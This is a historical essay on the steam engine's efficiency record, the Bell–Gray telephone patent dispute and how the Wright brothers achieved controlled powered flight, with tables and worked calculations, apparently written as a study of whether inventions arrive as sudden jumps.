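| Date | Engine | Duty (millions) | Coal per hp-hour (lb) | Thermal efficiency | Ratio | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1712 | Early Newcomen | 3.7 | 45 | 0.6% | – | – | Merchants and Mechanics |
| 1769 | Best Newcomen near Newcastle | 7.4 | 22 | 1.1% | 2.0 | 1.2% | Pole |
| 1772 | Smeaton's Newcomen | 9.45 | 17.6 | 1.4% | 1.3 | 8% | Nuvolari |
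| 1776 | Early Watt | 18 | 9.2 | 2.7% | 1.9 | 17% | Nuvolari |
| 1792 | Best Watt in Cornwall | 31 | 5.3 | 4.7% | 1.7 | 3.5% | Nuvolari |
| 1821 | Best Cornish | 42 | 4.0 | 6% | 1.3 | 1.0% | Nuvolari |
| 1844 | Best Cornish | 89 | 1.9 | 13% | 2.1 | 3.3% | Nuvolari |
| About 1890 | Triple-expansion marine engine | 111 | 1.5 | 17% | 1.2 | 0.5% | Technics History |
| About 2000 | Turbine | 267 | 0.6 | 40% | 2.4 | 0.8% | Visualizing Energy |

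The best duty grew by an average of 2.4 per cent a year from 1712 to 1844, but unevenly. It rose by a little over 1 per cent a year before 1769 and by more than 6 per cent a year from then until 1792. Growth slowed to 1 per cent a year until 1821 and then sped up again. Hotter steam accounts for only part of the later gain, because it raised Carnot's ceiling by about half while the best duty nearly tripled between 1792 and 1844. The Cornish engineers also enlarged the heating surface of their boilers, insulated their engines and improved the pumps.

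Average engines lagged far behind the best. Merchants and Mechanics puts coal consumption at 3.5 lb per horsepower-hour by the mid-1830s, close to the average for Cornwall but nearly twice what the best engines there burned. Technics History reports that typical ocean steamships still burned about 5 lb in the 1860s. Marine engineers caught up by compounding, letting steam expand in two or more cylinders in turn. The temperature in each cylinder then varies less, so less steam condenses on the walls. The triple-expansion engine used three such stages. Comparisons between ships and mines are rough, however, because duty also includes pump losses.

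### Was Watt's engine a jump?

Watt's first engines had a duty of about 18 million. That was 3.2 times the average in Smeaton's 1769 survey and 2.4 times the duty of the best engine in it, but only 1.9 times that of the engine Smeaton built in 1772. Smeaton tested a Watt engine and found that it burned 8.8 lb of coal per horsepower-hour, exactly half as much as his own.

The choice of baseline matters even more when we measure the gain in years of earlier progress. The best duty grew by about 1.6 per cent a year from 1712 to 1772. At that rate, raising it from 9.45 million to 18 million would have taken 41 years. It took 4, so Watt's engine was about 37 years early. If we use the 1769 average instead, the earlier growth rate falls to 0.7 per cent a year and Watt's engine appears more than 150 years early. By AI Impacts' definitions, this changes the discontinuity from moderate to large.

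Smeaton's engine is a better baseline than the average, which includes badly built and badly kept engines. The best of the 15 engines in his survey had 2.3 times the duty of the worst, although all had the same basic design. That gap is larger than the one between Watt's engine and Smeaton's. Still, Watt's gain looks like a real jump, because nothing earlier in the record matches a near doubling in four years. The size of the jump is uncertain because the earlier trend is based on very few engines. A straight-line trend through the best engines of 1712 and 1772 would make the jump equal to about 85 years of progress at the earlier rate, instead of 37.

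Boulton and Watt, the firm Watt formed with the Birmingham manufacturer Matthew Boulton, had a commercial interest in the baseline because it charged mine owners a third of the value of the coal its engine saved compared with a Newcomen engine. The 1778 trial at Poldice set the standard for this comparison, and both partners signed the report. An engine with a duty of 18 million saves 61 per cent of the coal compared with the Poldice duty of 7.04 million, but only about 48 per cent compared with Smeaton's 9.45 million, ignoring any difference between bushels.

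Watt thought of the separate condenser, the idea behind the jump, in 1765, but he built his first full-scale engines only in 1776 because they needed more accurate valves and cylinders than Newcomen's. John Wilkinson's new machine for boring cylinders, available from 1774, helped greatly, though Nuvolari cites the economist F. M. Scherer's judgement that Watt could have had moderate success without it.

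Other engineers soon found different ways to save fuel. In 1787 William Symington patented an engine that condensed its steam at the bottom of the cylinder, below a second, floating piston, and so kept the upper part hot. In trials at the Wanlockhead lead mines in 1791, two Symington engines had duties of 16.6 and 17.1 million, compared with 20.5 and 22.2 million for two Watt engines. Jonathan Hornblower patented the first compound engine in 1781, and one of his engines reached 27.2 million in a trial ten years later. Watt complained to Boulton in 1782 that Nature seemed to have "put the same things in several people heads at once". These rivals came after Watt, so their success is weak evidence that someone would soon have matched his engine without him.

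Watt's patent of 1769, which Parliament extended to 1800, covered almost any engine that used a separate condenser or drove its piston with steam. Boulton and Watt used it to obstruct Hornblower and others, and Nuvolari thinks it clearly slowed innovation. After it expired, Cornish mine owners were at first content to stop paying royalties and let their engines deteriorate. In 1811 one engine at Dolcoath mine had a duty of 13 million, while two others had duties of only 8 million each, less than Smeaton had achieved almost forty years before.

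### How long did engineers take to learn a new engine?

A new design may perform well in a trial long before most engineers can build and run it properly. Kitsikopoulos (2017), in *British engineering skills in the age of steam*, tested this with 111 records of fuel consumption from working Newcomen and Watt engines. Two experts of the period had drawn up tables of the fuel that an engine of a given horsepower ought to burn. Kitsikopoulos plotted these ideal rates as a curve for each type and measured how far the working engines' fuel consumption was from it. If engineers were becoming more skilled, the distance should have shrunk.

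He found no consistent trend in the first 25 years or so after each model appeared. The working engines came closer to the ideal, then moved away again. After those years they improved steadily. He attributes the improvement to learning by doing, after an initial period in which engineers got used to a different mechanism. The number of engineers building engines also grew, from little more than a dozen between 1706 and 1775 to at least 60 in the last quarter of the century.

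This pattern suggests that a jump in the best performance can precede a long period without clear progress in ordinary practice. But the evidence is thinner for Watt's engines than for Newcomen's. The study covers the eighteenth century, and Watt's first full-scale engines date from 1776, so there is hardly any time for a trend to appear after their first 25 years. The method also measures skill with a given design, so it cannot detect improvements to the design.

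### Why Cornish engineers shared their results

Cornwall had copper and tin but no coal, so ships had to bring its fuel from Wales. In 1811 a group of mine managers decided to publish the performance of their pumping engines every month. They appointed Joel Lean, a respected colleague, to compile the figures, and *Lean's Engine Reporter* continued until 1904. It listed each engine's main technical features, how its operators ran it and what duty it achieved. Any engineer could see which designs worked best and copy them.

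Trevithick built his high-pressure engine at the Wheal Prosper mine a year later and left others free to copy it. In 1827 Samuel Grose developed a system of insulation that raised the duty of the best engines above 60 million and then above 80 million, measured in Cornish bushels. He did not patent it either, although a scientific friend of Trevithick's advised him to. From 1821 to 1844, the average duty in Cornwall rose from 28 million to more than 50 million, and the best from 47 million to more than 100 million. Pole wrote that the improvements came so gradually that it was hard to say who had made each one, or when.

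Allen calls this kind of process "collective invention", in which competing firms publish their technical results and build on each other's findings. Nuvolari argues that the organisation of Cornish mining made sharing results worthwhile. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. The mines hired engineers job by job, and a high published duty brought an engineer more work. Sharing was also useful because nobody could reliably predict from theory how changing one part would affect the whole engine.

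Patent records support his account. Cornwall produced 9.4 per cent of British steam-engine patents between 1698 and 1812, if one includes those of Arthur Woolf, a Cornish engineer then working in London. Between 1813 and 1852, when Cornish engines were the most efficient in the country, its share was 0.9 per cent. Most mine owners waited for Woolf's patent on a compound engine to expire in 1818 before they installed one. Investors later commissioned a comparison of his design with a single-cylinder engine at the Wheal Alfred mine. In 1825 both reached about 42 million, and the mines chose the single cylinder because it was cheaper to build and maintain. Compounding begins to save fuel at pressures above about 60 pounds per square inch, which Cornish engineers rarely used.

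Publishing the results also gave engineers a motive to exaggerate. The historian Bridget Howard argues that Woolf was behind the *Reporter* and influenced its figures, and that this may explain why Lean's sons began to issue separate reports in 1827. Nuvolari compared the duties of the engines that moved to the new report for the four months before and after the split and found no major change. He also notes that Woolf's design did not win the 1825 trial, where inflated figures would have helped him most. These checks make systematic fraud in Woolf's favour less likely, but they would not reveal an error that affected every engine equally.

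It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from sharing. High-pressure engines arrived in Cornwall at about the same time as the *Reporter*, and expensive coal gave the mines a strong reason to save fuel anyway. Duty also rose fastest while the industry was expanding and building new engines, which gave engineers a chance to try out changes. When mining declined after the 1850s, average duty slowly fell, even though engineers still had the published results.

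### What the fuel figures leave out

A Newcomen engine moved too unevenly to drive most machinery directly. Mill owners who wanted steam power often used an engine to pump water back up to a waterwheel, which combined the losses of both machines. In 1780 James Pickard patented the use of a crank to turn an engine's up-and-down motion into rotation, with a heavy flywheel to steady it. Watt patented a set of gears that did the same job, and then a double-acting engine, in which steam pushed the piston both ways. A cotton mill installed one of his rotary engines in 1785. By 1800, 62 per cent of the 496 engines that Boulton and Watt had built were rotary. Rotary motion opened a large new market for steam, but the change would hardly show in a record of duty.

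Fuel efficiency is also an imperfect guide to cost, since an engine's owner had to pay for the machine, its repairs and the operator's wages. *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* estimates that engines by Boulton and Watt and a similar maker cost £24 to £25 per horsepower a year to run. Compound engines had cut this to a little under £15 by the 1840s.

Around 1800 Trevithick built a small high-pressure engine without a condenser or a beam. It released its used steam into the air, so it was called a "puffer". It burned about 25 per cent more coal than a Watt engine, so its duty was lower, but it was compact and cheap to install. Its compactness mattered for locomotives, which need enough power for their own weight. Trevithick and others experimented with "travelling engines", and in 1814 George Stephenson built one that pulled 30 tons at four miles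 an hour. His *Rocket* of 1829 pulled 20 tons at up to twenty miles an hour. Britain had 2,400 kilometres of railway by 1840 and 30,100 by 1900.

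## Why did two inventors file for the telephone on the same day?

Watt's rivals built their engines after his, but Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray designed the telephone at almost the same time. On 14 February 1876, the U.S. Patent Office received papers from both men describing how to send speech along a wire. Bell taught deaf pupils in Boston, and Gray was a professional electrical inventor in Chicago. Both were trying to build a better telegraph, and that research led each of them to the telephone, which explains why their designs came so close together. Filing on the same day was probably luck, unless Bell's lawyers had learned what Gray was about to file, as one historian has alleged.

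### Why a telegraph could not carry speech

A telegraph operator presses a key to turn a current on and releases it to turn the current off, which is enough to send dots and dashes. A sound, however, is a continuous rise and fall in air pressure. Its pitch depends on how often the pattern repeats, and its loudness depends on the size of the variations. Two vowels sung on the same note differ in the detailed shape of the wave. A current that switches on and off 200 times a second can reproduce the pitch of a note, but it loses most of the information about loudness and wave shape. To carry speech, the current has to rise and fall in the same pattern as the air pressure.

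Charles Bourseul, a French telegraph engineer, came close to this idea in an 1854 article, which the U.S. Supreme Court later printed in translation in its report of the *Telephone Cases*. Bourseul proposed that a person speak near a flexible disk that alternately made and broke the connection to a battery, while a second disk far away vibrated in step. He reasoned that reproducing the vibrations exactly would reproduce the syllables exactly. He saw that the receiving disk would vibrate with constant intensity, whatever the speaker did, but he thought this would not change the sounds.

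The German schoolmaster Philipp Reis built an instrument of this kind in 1861. Sound moved a membrane of pig's intestine that carried a strip of platinum. The strip touched a platinum wire and closed a circuit, then drew away and opened it. At the other end, the current ran through a coil around a knitting needle, which vibrated as it gained and lost its magnetism. An audience in Frankfurt heard melodies sung in a house 300 feet away. The instrument could also transmit three-note piano chords and most consonants, but the vowels were indistinct. Reis drew sounds as curves and wrote that a listener would hear the original sound if an apparatus reproduced its curve, but his make-and-break contact could not reproduce it.

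Reis's telephone could transmit speech after a slight adjustment. Beauchamp (2010), in *Who Invented the Telephone?*, explains that if a user tightened the membrane or put a weight on the contact, the circuit could stay closed while the current varied. Reis was therefore an important precursor. Whether he was also the inventor depends on whether he gets credit for something his instrument could do but that he had not designed it to do.

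Antonio Meucci, an Italian-born machinist on Staten Island, filed a notice of a speaking telegraph with the Patent Office in 1871. He said he had invented it in Havana in 1849 or 1850. He never filed a full patent application, explaining that a ferry explosion had left him an invalid. Few people knew of his claim until a Philadelphia syndicate took it up in the 1880s to challenge Bell's patent. The notice shows that Meucci aimed to transmit speech before Bell and Gray filed, but not that he had a working instrument.

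### Two searches for a better telegraph

Until 1872, each American telegraph wire could carry only one message at a time. Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, then adopted a system that sent two, one in each direction. *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1981) describes how this success encouraged both Bell and Gray to look for a way to send many more at once. The country had some 250,000 miles of telegraph wire by the mid-1870s, so the inventor of such a system could charge almost any price for it.

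Both men tried to build a "harmonic telegraph", in which each message had its own musical pitch. At the receiving end, a metal reed tuned to that pitch would respond only to that message. But make-and-break transmitters interfere with one another. If several transmitters, all tuned differently, each close the same circuit half the time, the circuit is closed 75 per cent of the time with two transmitters and about 97 per cent with five. The current is then almost continuous, and the receivers can hardly detect the separate pulses.

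Smoothly varying currents simply add together. If one transmitter sends a tone at 400 cycles a second and another sends one at 500, the current in the line is

*i*(*t*) = *I*₀ + *a* sin(2π · 400*t*) + *b* sin(2π · 500*t*),

and each reed can still pick out its own tone. Bell gave essentially this argument in his 1876 patent. A current that can carry many tones at once can also carry a voice, which is itself a mixture of tones. The telegraph problem thus led directly to the telephone.

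Gray's work began by accident early in 1874, when he found his nephew playing with an electrical circuit in the bathroom. When the boy held one wire of the circuit and rubbed his hand on the zinc bathtub, the tub hummed at the same pitch as a vibrating reed in the apparatus. Gray left his job to study the effect, with money from Samuel White, a dental equipment manufacturer. Within weeks he had thought of using it to send music, multiple telegraph messages and the human voice. Experts discouraged him from pursuing the voice. A telegraph journal dismissed Reis's telephone as a curiosity, and one of Gray's own patent lawyers called it a toy. On 1 January 1875 Gray found that he could produce voicelike sounds by changing the pressure between two contacts, and concluded that a simple device could transmit speech. But he returned to the harmonic telegraph, which he expected to be far more profitable.

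Bell knew more about speech than about electricity. He had studied vowel sounds and read the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz's work on acoustics. He started on the harmonic telegraph late in 1872 and worked faster after hearing about Gray's experiments in the spring of 1874, so their work was not entirely independent. His backer, Gardiner Hubbard, also wanted him to concentrate on telegraphy, but speech interested Bell more.

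On 2 June 1875 Bell's assistant, Thomas Watson, plucked a transmitter reed, and Bell heard its overtones as well as its main note. According to Invention & Technology's *The Bell-Gray Controversy*, he realised that the wire could carry a wave as complex as the human voice. The next day he built a telephone in which the speaker's voice moved a piece of iron near an electromagnet. The movement disturbed the magnetic field, which induced a varying current in the coil. The current was very weak, and the telephone produced only muffled sounds.

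### An application and a caveat

Bell signed his patent application, "Improvement in Telegraphy", on 20 January 1876. Most of it concerned sending several messages at once, but one drawing shows a cone directing a voice onto a membrane, and Bell wrote that a similar sound would come from the receiver. His fifth claim covered transmitting "vocal or other sounds" with a current whose variations matched the vibrations of the air. Broadband Breakfast's *Telephone's Rise Was Shaped by Courts and Lobbying, Not Just Wires* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that the patent never described a speaking telephone, although Bell had not yet transmitted an intelligible sentence when he signed the application.

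Gray filed a caveat, as Meucci had. A caveat was a confidential notice, lasting a year, that reserved time to finish an invention before applying for a patent. If someone else applied for a conflicting patent during that year, the Patent Office had to notify the caveat's filer, who then had three months to submit a full application. Gray wanted to let people far apart hold conversations, and he described his purpose more plainly than Bell did.

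On 19 February the examiner, Zenas Wilber, notified Gray that his caveat conflicted with another application on three points, including varying the resistance to vary the current. Six days later Wilber withdrew the notice, writing that he had misunderstood the rights of the parties. Bell received his patent on 7 March. By the usual account, his application had reached the office a few hours before Gray's caveat, but American law gave a patent to the first inventor regardless of who filed first, so Gray could still have contested Bell's patent. Hounshell reports that he dropped the matter on the advice of his lawyer and White.

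Bell then tried a transmitter that used varying resistance. By Ohm's law, the current in a circuit equals the voltage divided by the resistance. Bell attached a needle to a diaphragm and dipped the needle in slightly acidic water. When his voice pushed the needle deeper, more of its surface touched the water, so the resistance fell and the current rose. On 10 March he used this device to ask Watson to come to him. Watson heard the words down the hall, through one of the induction instruments Bell had used for months.

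### Did Bell take Gray's idea?

Gray's caveat also described a rod that a diaphragm moves up and down in water, although he expected the resistance to change with the distance between the rod and a second conductor below it. Bell's patent includes a short passage on varying the resistance with a wire that vibrates in "mercury or some other liquid". Beauchamp notes that a version Bell had notarised shortly before he applied did not contain this idea. A. Edward Evenson argued in *The Telephone Patent Conspiracy of 1876* (2000) that Bell's lawyers had learned of Gray's idea and added the passage. Seth Shulman accused Bell himself of theft in *The Telephone Gambit* (2008), largely because Bell's notebook contains a sketch of a liquid transmitter much like Gray's, which Bell drew just after a trip to Washington.

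Wilber gave the most damaging testimony against Bell. In April 1886 he swore that he had shown Bell the caveat and that he owed money to one of Bell's lawyers. Bell denied under oath that he had seen it, though he had testified earlier that he and Wilber discussed it in general terms. Court documents support Wilber's claim about the debt. But Wilber had sworn the opposite in October 1885, and American Heritage (2008) points out that lawyers for a company trying to break Bell's patent helped to write the later statement. His testimony is therefore poor evidence for either side.

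Bell's defenders reply that he had used wires dipping into mercury since about 1873. But a neighbour who watched the early experiments described a tuning fork that made and broke the circuit in the mercury, as a telegraph key would, which weakens this evidence. A stronger argument is that Bell's patent application of February 1875 included a way to strengthen and weaken a current without breaking it. He had also built his induction telephone eight months before Gray filed. Invention & Technology emphasises that this design, not the liquid transmitter, led to the first commercial telephones.

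Beauchamp finds the evidence of copying "circumstantial but suggestive", while Hounshell treats the episode as a classic simultaneous invention. Both could be right. Even if someone improperly added the passage about liquids, the telephone would still be a multiple, because Bell already had a design for an electrical telephone and nobody has shown that Gray took his own design from Bell. But the shared filing date would be less of a coincidence if Bell's lawyers had hurried to the Patent Office because they knew Gray was coming.

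### What Edison's transmitter added

The water in Bell's liquid transmitter spilled easily, and the needle was hard to adjust, so he returned to induction. In 1877 he spoke from Salem to Watson in Boston, about 15 miles away. But in an induction transmitter, the speaker's voice had to supply the energy for the varying part of the current, so the sound at the other end was faint.

Thomas Edison, whose telephone patents went to Western Union, used a battery to power his transmitter, so the voice only had to control the current. The diaphragm pressed on a piece of carbon, whose resistance falls under pressure. If a 3-volt battery powers a 30-ohm circuit and the voice changes the resistance by 3 ohms in either direction, the current varies between about 91 and 111 milliamperes.

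A long line could have a resistance of 1,000 ohms, so a change of 3 ohms would alter the current by only 0.3 per cent. Edison therefore kept the battery and carbon in a short local circuit and used an induction coil to pass the variations to the line at a higher voltage. Emile Berliner and Francis Blake also developed improved transmitters, and Beauchamp considers such devices indispensable to the telephone's commercial success. Receivers still worked on Bell's principle, but these transmitters varied the resistance, as described in Gray's caveat and the disputed passage of Bell's patent. That passage therefore mattered more than the failure of the liquid transmitter suggests.

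### How the courts chose one inventor

American courts read a patent broadly if they judged the invention to be pioneering. If progress had come step by step, they limited each inventor's patent to his own device. The owner of a valuable patent therefore had good reason to present the invention as a sudden break from earlier work.

The Bell Telephone Company began its campaign in 1878 by suing an agent of Western Union, which controlled Gray's and Edison's patents. Bell wanted his lawyer, Chauncey Smith, to stress the claims about varying currents. Smith insisted on the fifth claim, about transmitting sounds, to avoid a long argument over electrical theory. Western Union settled in 1879, which took Gray out of the contest before any judge had ruled on his claim. Under the settlement, Western Union left the telephone business, accepted Bell's priority over Gray and Edison, and gave the Bell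 company exclusive rights to its telephone patents in return for a minority stake.

In 1881 Judge John Lowell ruled in another case that Bell had discovered "a new art", the transmission of speech by electricity. His patent therefore covered later instruments invented by others, such as Edison's. Bell's company eventually filed about 600 suits. Its rivals searched for earlier inventors and found a promising candidate, Daniel Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic who said he had built telephones in the 1860s. His lawyers collected 8,000 pages of testimony.

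In 1888 the U.S. Supreme Court decided the combined appeals, and the majority held that the "vocal or other sounds" in the fifth claim of Bell's patent included speech. It also held that Bell had to describe a practicable method but did not have to perfect it before he applied. The majority rejected the charge of fraud as well. A lawyer for Drawbaugh's company had produced what he called Bell's original application, with suspicious changes in pencil, but Bell's lawyer James Storrow identified it as an earlier draft for an English patent, with his own notes on it.

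Bell won by four votes to three. The dissenters believed Drawbaugh's witnesses, and Justice Joseph Bradley suggested that Bell's fame had influenced opinion, much as patriotic Britons gave Watt the credit for improving the steam engine. Beauchamp suspects that Bradley's dislike of monopolies influenced his own vote. The Court had to decide who was first to invent "the telephone", although the instrument then in use combined the work of several people. The law thus officially treated what Merton would call a multiple as a singleton.

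The Bell company's successor, AT&T, kept Bell at the centre of its publicity for decades. In 1936 the Patent Office put him first on a list of America's twelve greatest inventors. British opinion was more reserved. In 1885 Britain's leading electrical journal called the broad American reading of the fifth claim preposterous. In 1913 the Royal Society gave Bell a medal for "his share in the invention of the Telephone".

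## What did the Wright brothers add to a century of work on flight?

When Orville Wright took off on 17 December 1903, no rival was as close behind him as Gray had been behind Bell, and nobody else built an equally controllable aeroplane for several years. Yet most of the machine's elements were old. Fixed wings, stabilising tails, piloted gliders and engine-driven models all existed before the brothers began. The brothers added a way to control the machine, accurate data on wings and an efficient propeller. Because an aeroplane can't sustain powered flight until its performance passes a threshold, these advances produced only better gliders until late 1903, when they produced a working aeroplane.

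### What experimenters knew by 1899

A bird's flapping wings both hold it up and drive it forward, and many early designers tried to copy them. George Cayley, a Yorkshire landowner, separated the two functions. In 1799 he sketched a craft with a fixed wing for lift and paddles for propulsion, and in 1809–10 he published the theory in three papers. This let later designers work on wings and engines separately. Alphonse Pénaud flew rubber-powered models with propellers in France from 1871, according to lecture notes from Clemson University. Horatio Phillips developed curved wing sections in Britain.

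Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, measured the lift of curved surfaces and published his results in 1889. He then built and flew gliders, covering up to 250 metres, until he died after a crash in August 1896. In a 1901 lecture, reprinted in Wright and Wright's *The Early History of the Airplane* (2008), Wilbur Wright estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, and said he thought this lack of practice was the main reason the problem of flight remained unsolved.

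Octave Chanute, a railway engineer in Chicago, collected the results of earlier experiments in *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894) and corresponded with experimenters in several countries. He also built a glider with two wings, one above the other, braced like a bridge. The Wrights adapted this structure for their own machines.

In May 1896 Samuel Langley, the astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, launched a steam-powered model from a houseboat on the Potomac. Air & Space's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* reports that it flew about 3,300 feet in 90 seconds. That was almost four times as far as the Wrights' best flight of 1903. A record of the distance flown by powered aeroplanes, piloted or not, would therefore show no jump at Kitty Hawk.

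Engines were also improving, largely because of the motor car. Stephen Balzer built New York's first home-grown automobile in 1894, and its light engine led Langley to hire him to build one for a full-sized aeroplane, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley's Feat—and Folly*. In his lecture, Wilbur said that engineers could already build wings that would lift a pilot and an engine, and engines powerful enough to drive them. He pointed to an 8,000-pound machine that had lifted itself in the early 1890s but failed because its operators could not balance or steer it. He thought all the other difficulties were minor, although results from his own gliders were already showing that the published data on wings were unreliable.

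### Steering a machine that would not balance itself

An aircraft can raise or lower its nose (pitch), tip to one side (roll) or swing its nose left or right (yaw). Most designers before the Wrights wanted a machine that would right itself, so they often set the wings in a shallow V. This worked in calm air, but it tended to make the machine rock, and gusts upset it. The Wrights instead built machines with little tendency to right themselves and gave the pilot controls to keep them balanced.

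Lilienthal kept his balance by shifting his body. This method fails on larger machines, because the pilot's weight stays the same while the force of a gust grows with the area of the wings. The Wrights decided to twist the wings instead. If the right wing meets the air at a steeper angle than the left, it normally gets more lift and rises. This correcting force comes from the wings, so it also grows with their area. The brothers tested this "wing warping" in 1899 on a kite with a five-foot span. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Wilbur then planned to combine it with a two-deck glider like Chanute's. A horizontal surface in front of the wings controlled pitch.

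When the brothers began gliding, they found a problem that had not appeared when they flew the machines as kites. The wing with the steeper angle sometimes sank, and the glider turned the wrong way. The steeper angle also increased drag, which slowed that wing, and it lost more lift from the lower speed than it gained from the angle. The brothers tried adding a fixed vertical fin at the back, but this made the glider more dangerous. In 1902 they replaced the fin with a movable rudder and linked it to the wing-warping wires, so that the pilot worked both with one movement. The pilot could now control the glider about all three axes. That autumn the brothers made some glides of more than 600 feet, and some against a 36-mile-an-hour wind.

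### Why the first gliders lacked lift

The Wrights calculated the size of their wings from an equation that NASA gives as

*L* = *k* *V*² *A* *c*_L.

Here *L* is the lift in pounds, *V* is the speed through the air in miles per hour and *A* is the wing area in square feet. The pressure coefficient *k* is the force on a flat plate of one square foot moving face-on through the air at one mile per hour. The lift coefficient *c*_L is the wing's lift divided by the drag of a flat plate of the same area. It depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air.

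The Wrights used *k* = 0.005, a value named after the engineer John Smeaton, and the lift coefficients from Lilienthal's tables. By these figures, their 1901 glider should have supported itself and its pilot, 240 pounds in all, in a 17-mile-an-hour wind at an angle of three degrees, but it could not lift even its own 100 pounds. Its measured lift was about a third of the prediction.

Wilbur suspected several errors at once. He thought that their wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high, which matters because lift depends on the square of the speed. He thought that Smeaton's coefficient was too large, and that Lilienthal's figure for three degrees was almost 50 per cent too high for their wing. If we use the value of *k* that the brothers later adopted, 0.0033, the actual lift should have been roughly

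(1/1.15)² × (0.0033/0.005) × (1/1.5) ≈ 0.33

of the prediction. No single error explains the shortfall.

The brothers built a wind tunnel and tested model wings in it from September to December 1901. They designed a balance that set the lift of a model wing against the drag of a flat plate in the same stream of air. Both forces are proportional to Smeaton's coefficient, *k*, and to the square of the airspeed, *V*², so these quantities cancel. The balance therefore gave the lift coefficient directly, and the brothers could compare wings without knowing *k* or the exact airspeed. They measured nearly 50 surfaces at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2½ degrees.

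The Wrights found that the pressure on a square plate was greater at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, which contradicted all earlier measurements and almost made them doubt their instruments. To check the result, they made a weather vane from two plates set 80 degrees apart. If the earlier tables were right, the vane would point steadily into the wind with each plate at 40 degrees. The Wrights' own figures implied that the slightest disturbance would increase the pressure on the plate at the smaller angle and push the vane further round, until the plates stood at about 30 and 50 degrees. When they tested the vane, it turned as their figures predicted.

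The tunnel tests partly vindicated Lilienthal. NASA explains that his data were correct for his own wings, which were short and roughly elliptical, but did not apply to the Wrights' long rectangular ones. Smeaton's coefficient was wrong, and the modern value is 0.00326. *Kitty Hawk in a Box* also concludes that Lilienthal's tables were largely right and the coefficient was wrong. Wilbur and Orville's 1908 statement that they had cast aside all existing data was therefore somewhat unfair to Lilienthal.

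### A propeller is a wing that turns

The brothers expected to borrow a theory of propellers from marine engineers, but found only rules of thumb. They therefore treated each blade as a wing moving along a spiral, and used their wind-tunnel data to calculate its lift, which acts as forward thrust. This was difficult because the speed and angle of the air at the blade depend on how fast the aeroplane moves, how fast the propeller turns and how much the propeller has already accelerated the air. They argued about it for months, often until each had adopted the other's original view. Their first propellers turned 66 per cent of the power they received into useful work, about a third more than Langley or the British-based inventor Hiram Maxim had managed.

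The Wrights asked motor manufacturers for an engine that gave eight horsepower and weighed no more than 200 pounds. Most were too busy, and the one motor on offer seemed too weak. With the help of their mechanic, Charles Taylor, the brothers had their own four-cylinder engine running on a test block six weeks after they started to design it. It gave 16 horsepower for a few seconds and 12 after a minute. The extra power let them build a stronger and heavier aeroplane than they had planned.

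The Wrights' engine was mediocre for its day. *1903 Wright Flyer Specifications Isometric 11x17* gives its weight as 152 pounds, or nearly 13 pounds per horsepower. Langley's aeroplane, which failed, had a better engine. His assistant, Charles Manly, had rebuilt Balzer's engine to produce 52 horsepower. *Manned Flight Attempts* puts its weight at 124 pounds, or less than 2½ pounds per horsepower, although the two weights may leave out different accessories.

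Lemley, drawing on the historian John Anderson, argues that the Wrights invented one critical improvement, wing warping linked to a rudder, and otherwise used existing technology. This is a fair list of the airplane's parts, but it leaves out the Wrights' wind tunnel data and propeller theory. Without these, they would probably not have flown with a 12-horsepower engine.

### How fast is fast enough?

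The 1903 Flyer weighed 605 pounds and its pilot about 145, and its wings had an area of 510 square feet. In the telegram that Orville sent to his father on the day of the flights, printed in *The Achievement of Flight*, he gave the average speed through the air as 31 miles per hour. To support 750 pounds at that speed, the wings needed a lift coefficient of about 0.464:

0.0033 × 31² × 510 × 0.464 ≈ 750 lb.

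At half the speed and the same angle, the lift falls to a quarter, or about 188 pounds, and the machine stays on the ground.

A pilot can get more lift at low speed by raising the nose, but only up to the angle at which the air stops flowing smoothly over the wing and the lift collapses. Suppose that the Flyer's lift coefficient could reach 0.8 at most. At 23 miles per hour the wings could then lift 712 pounds, which is too little, and at 24 miles per hour they could lift 776 pounds, which is enough. An increase of one mile per hour would separate a machine that cannot fly from one that can. For a machine of weight *W* and maximum lift coefficient *c*_max, the threshold speed is

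*V*_min = √(*W* / (*k* *A* *c*_max)).

A lighter frame, a larger wing or a better wing shape lowers this speed, and more thrust helps the machine reach it.

The engine also has to overcome drag to maintain speed. The Flyer's engine produced 12 horsepower. The chains to the propellers lost about 5 per cent of that, and the propellers lost about a third of the rest. The remaining 7½ horsepower gave about 92 pounds of thrust at 31 miles per hour. Orville, quoted in *Wright Flyer*, recalled that they had calculated that a 630-pound machine would need 90 pounds of thrust. If the propellers had been only as good as Maxim's or Langley's, the thrust would have been about 69 pounds and the Flyer would probably not have stayed up.

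The wind helped with the launch. During the first flight, the Flyer moved at about 10 feet per second over the ground, against a wind of more than 35 feet per second. Standing still on its track, it would already have had about 60 per cent of its flying lift at the same angle to the wind.

### From 120 feet to 145 miles

The brothers made four flights on 17 December. A gust then overturned the parked machine and damaged it too badly to fly again that year. They built new aeroplanes in 1904 and 1905 and flew them over a pasture near Dayton, Ohio. The table lists the first flight and some of the longest flights that followed.

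| Date | Pilot | Distance | Duration |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 17 December 1903, first flight | Orville Wright | 120 ft | 12 s |
| 17 December 1903, fourth flight | Wilbur Wright | 852 ft | 59 s |
| 9 November 1904 | Wilbur Wright | 2¾ miles | 5 min |
| 5 October 1905 | Wilbur Wright | 24 miles | 40 min |
| 31 December 1908 | Wilbur Wright | 77 miles | 2 h 20 min |
| 27 August 1909 | Henri Farman | 112 miles | 3 h 5 min |
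| 3 November 1909 | Henri Farman | 145 miles | 4 h 18 min |

The figures for 1903 are distances over the ground. Orville calculated that the first flight was equivalent to 540 feet in still air, and by the same reasoning the fourth was equivalent to about half a mile. His telegram gives the longest flight as 57 seconds, while his 1913 article gives 59.

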